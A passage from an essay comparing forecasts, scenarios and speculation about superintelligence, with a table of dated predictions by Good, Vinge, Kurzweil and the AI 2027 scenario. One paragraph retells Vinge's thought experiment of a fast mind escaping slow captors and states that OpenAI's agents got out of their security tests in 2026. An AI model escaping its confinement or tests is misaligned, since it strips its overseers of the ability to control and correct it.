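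O'Sullivan's best point is that a prediction can help bring itself about. Money raised on the promise of superhuman AI pays for the computers and researchers that might produce it, leaving less for other approaches to AI. This could make the near-term claim come true sooner, but it doesn't help the cosmic claim, because investment can't change how far light can travel.

### Forecasts, scenarios and speculation in the main texts

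Speculation can be useful even when it turns out to be wrong. Good edited a book of what he called partly baked ideas, and wrote that it is "often better to be stimulating and wrong than boring and right". Bareis and colleagues agree that speculation can free people from habits of thought if it starts from solid premises. O'Sullivan grants that abstract arguments about superintelligence clarified questions of control that later helped more practical work on AI safety.

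In his essay, Vinge asks readers to imagine a dog's mind running at enormous speed, and then asks whether a thousand years of dog life would ever add up to a human insight. The example exposes the assumption that a faster mind is also a deeper one, which many arguments from computing speed rely on.

He also asks readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. Over years of their own time, the readers would surely find a way out. This was only a thought experiment in 1993, but thinking about confinement early was useful because it became a practical problem in 2026, when OpenAI's agents got out of their security tests.

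Readers may trust a speculation as much as a forecast. The genre makes this mistake easier because a dated claim and speculation about the future of the universe can appear in the same book, in the same tone and with similar charts. The table separates the claims by the date and probability their authors gave.

| Text | What it predicts | Date | Stated probability | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
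| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 | "More probable than not" | Forecast, which failed |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | He would be "surprised" otherwise | Loose forecast, followed by speculation about what comes next |
| Kurzweil's 2029 claim | Human-level AI | By 2029 | None | Close to a forecast |
| Kurzweil's Epoch Six | Intelligence fills the universe | Before 2200 with a way round the speed of light, otherwise billions of years | None | Speculation |
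| *AI 2027* | One detailed course of AI development | Mostly up to 2027 | None for the story as a whole | Scenario |
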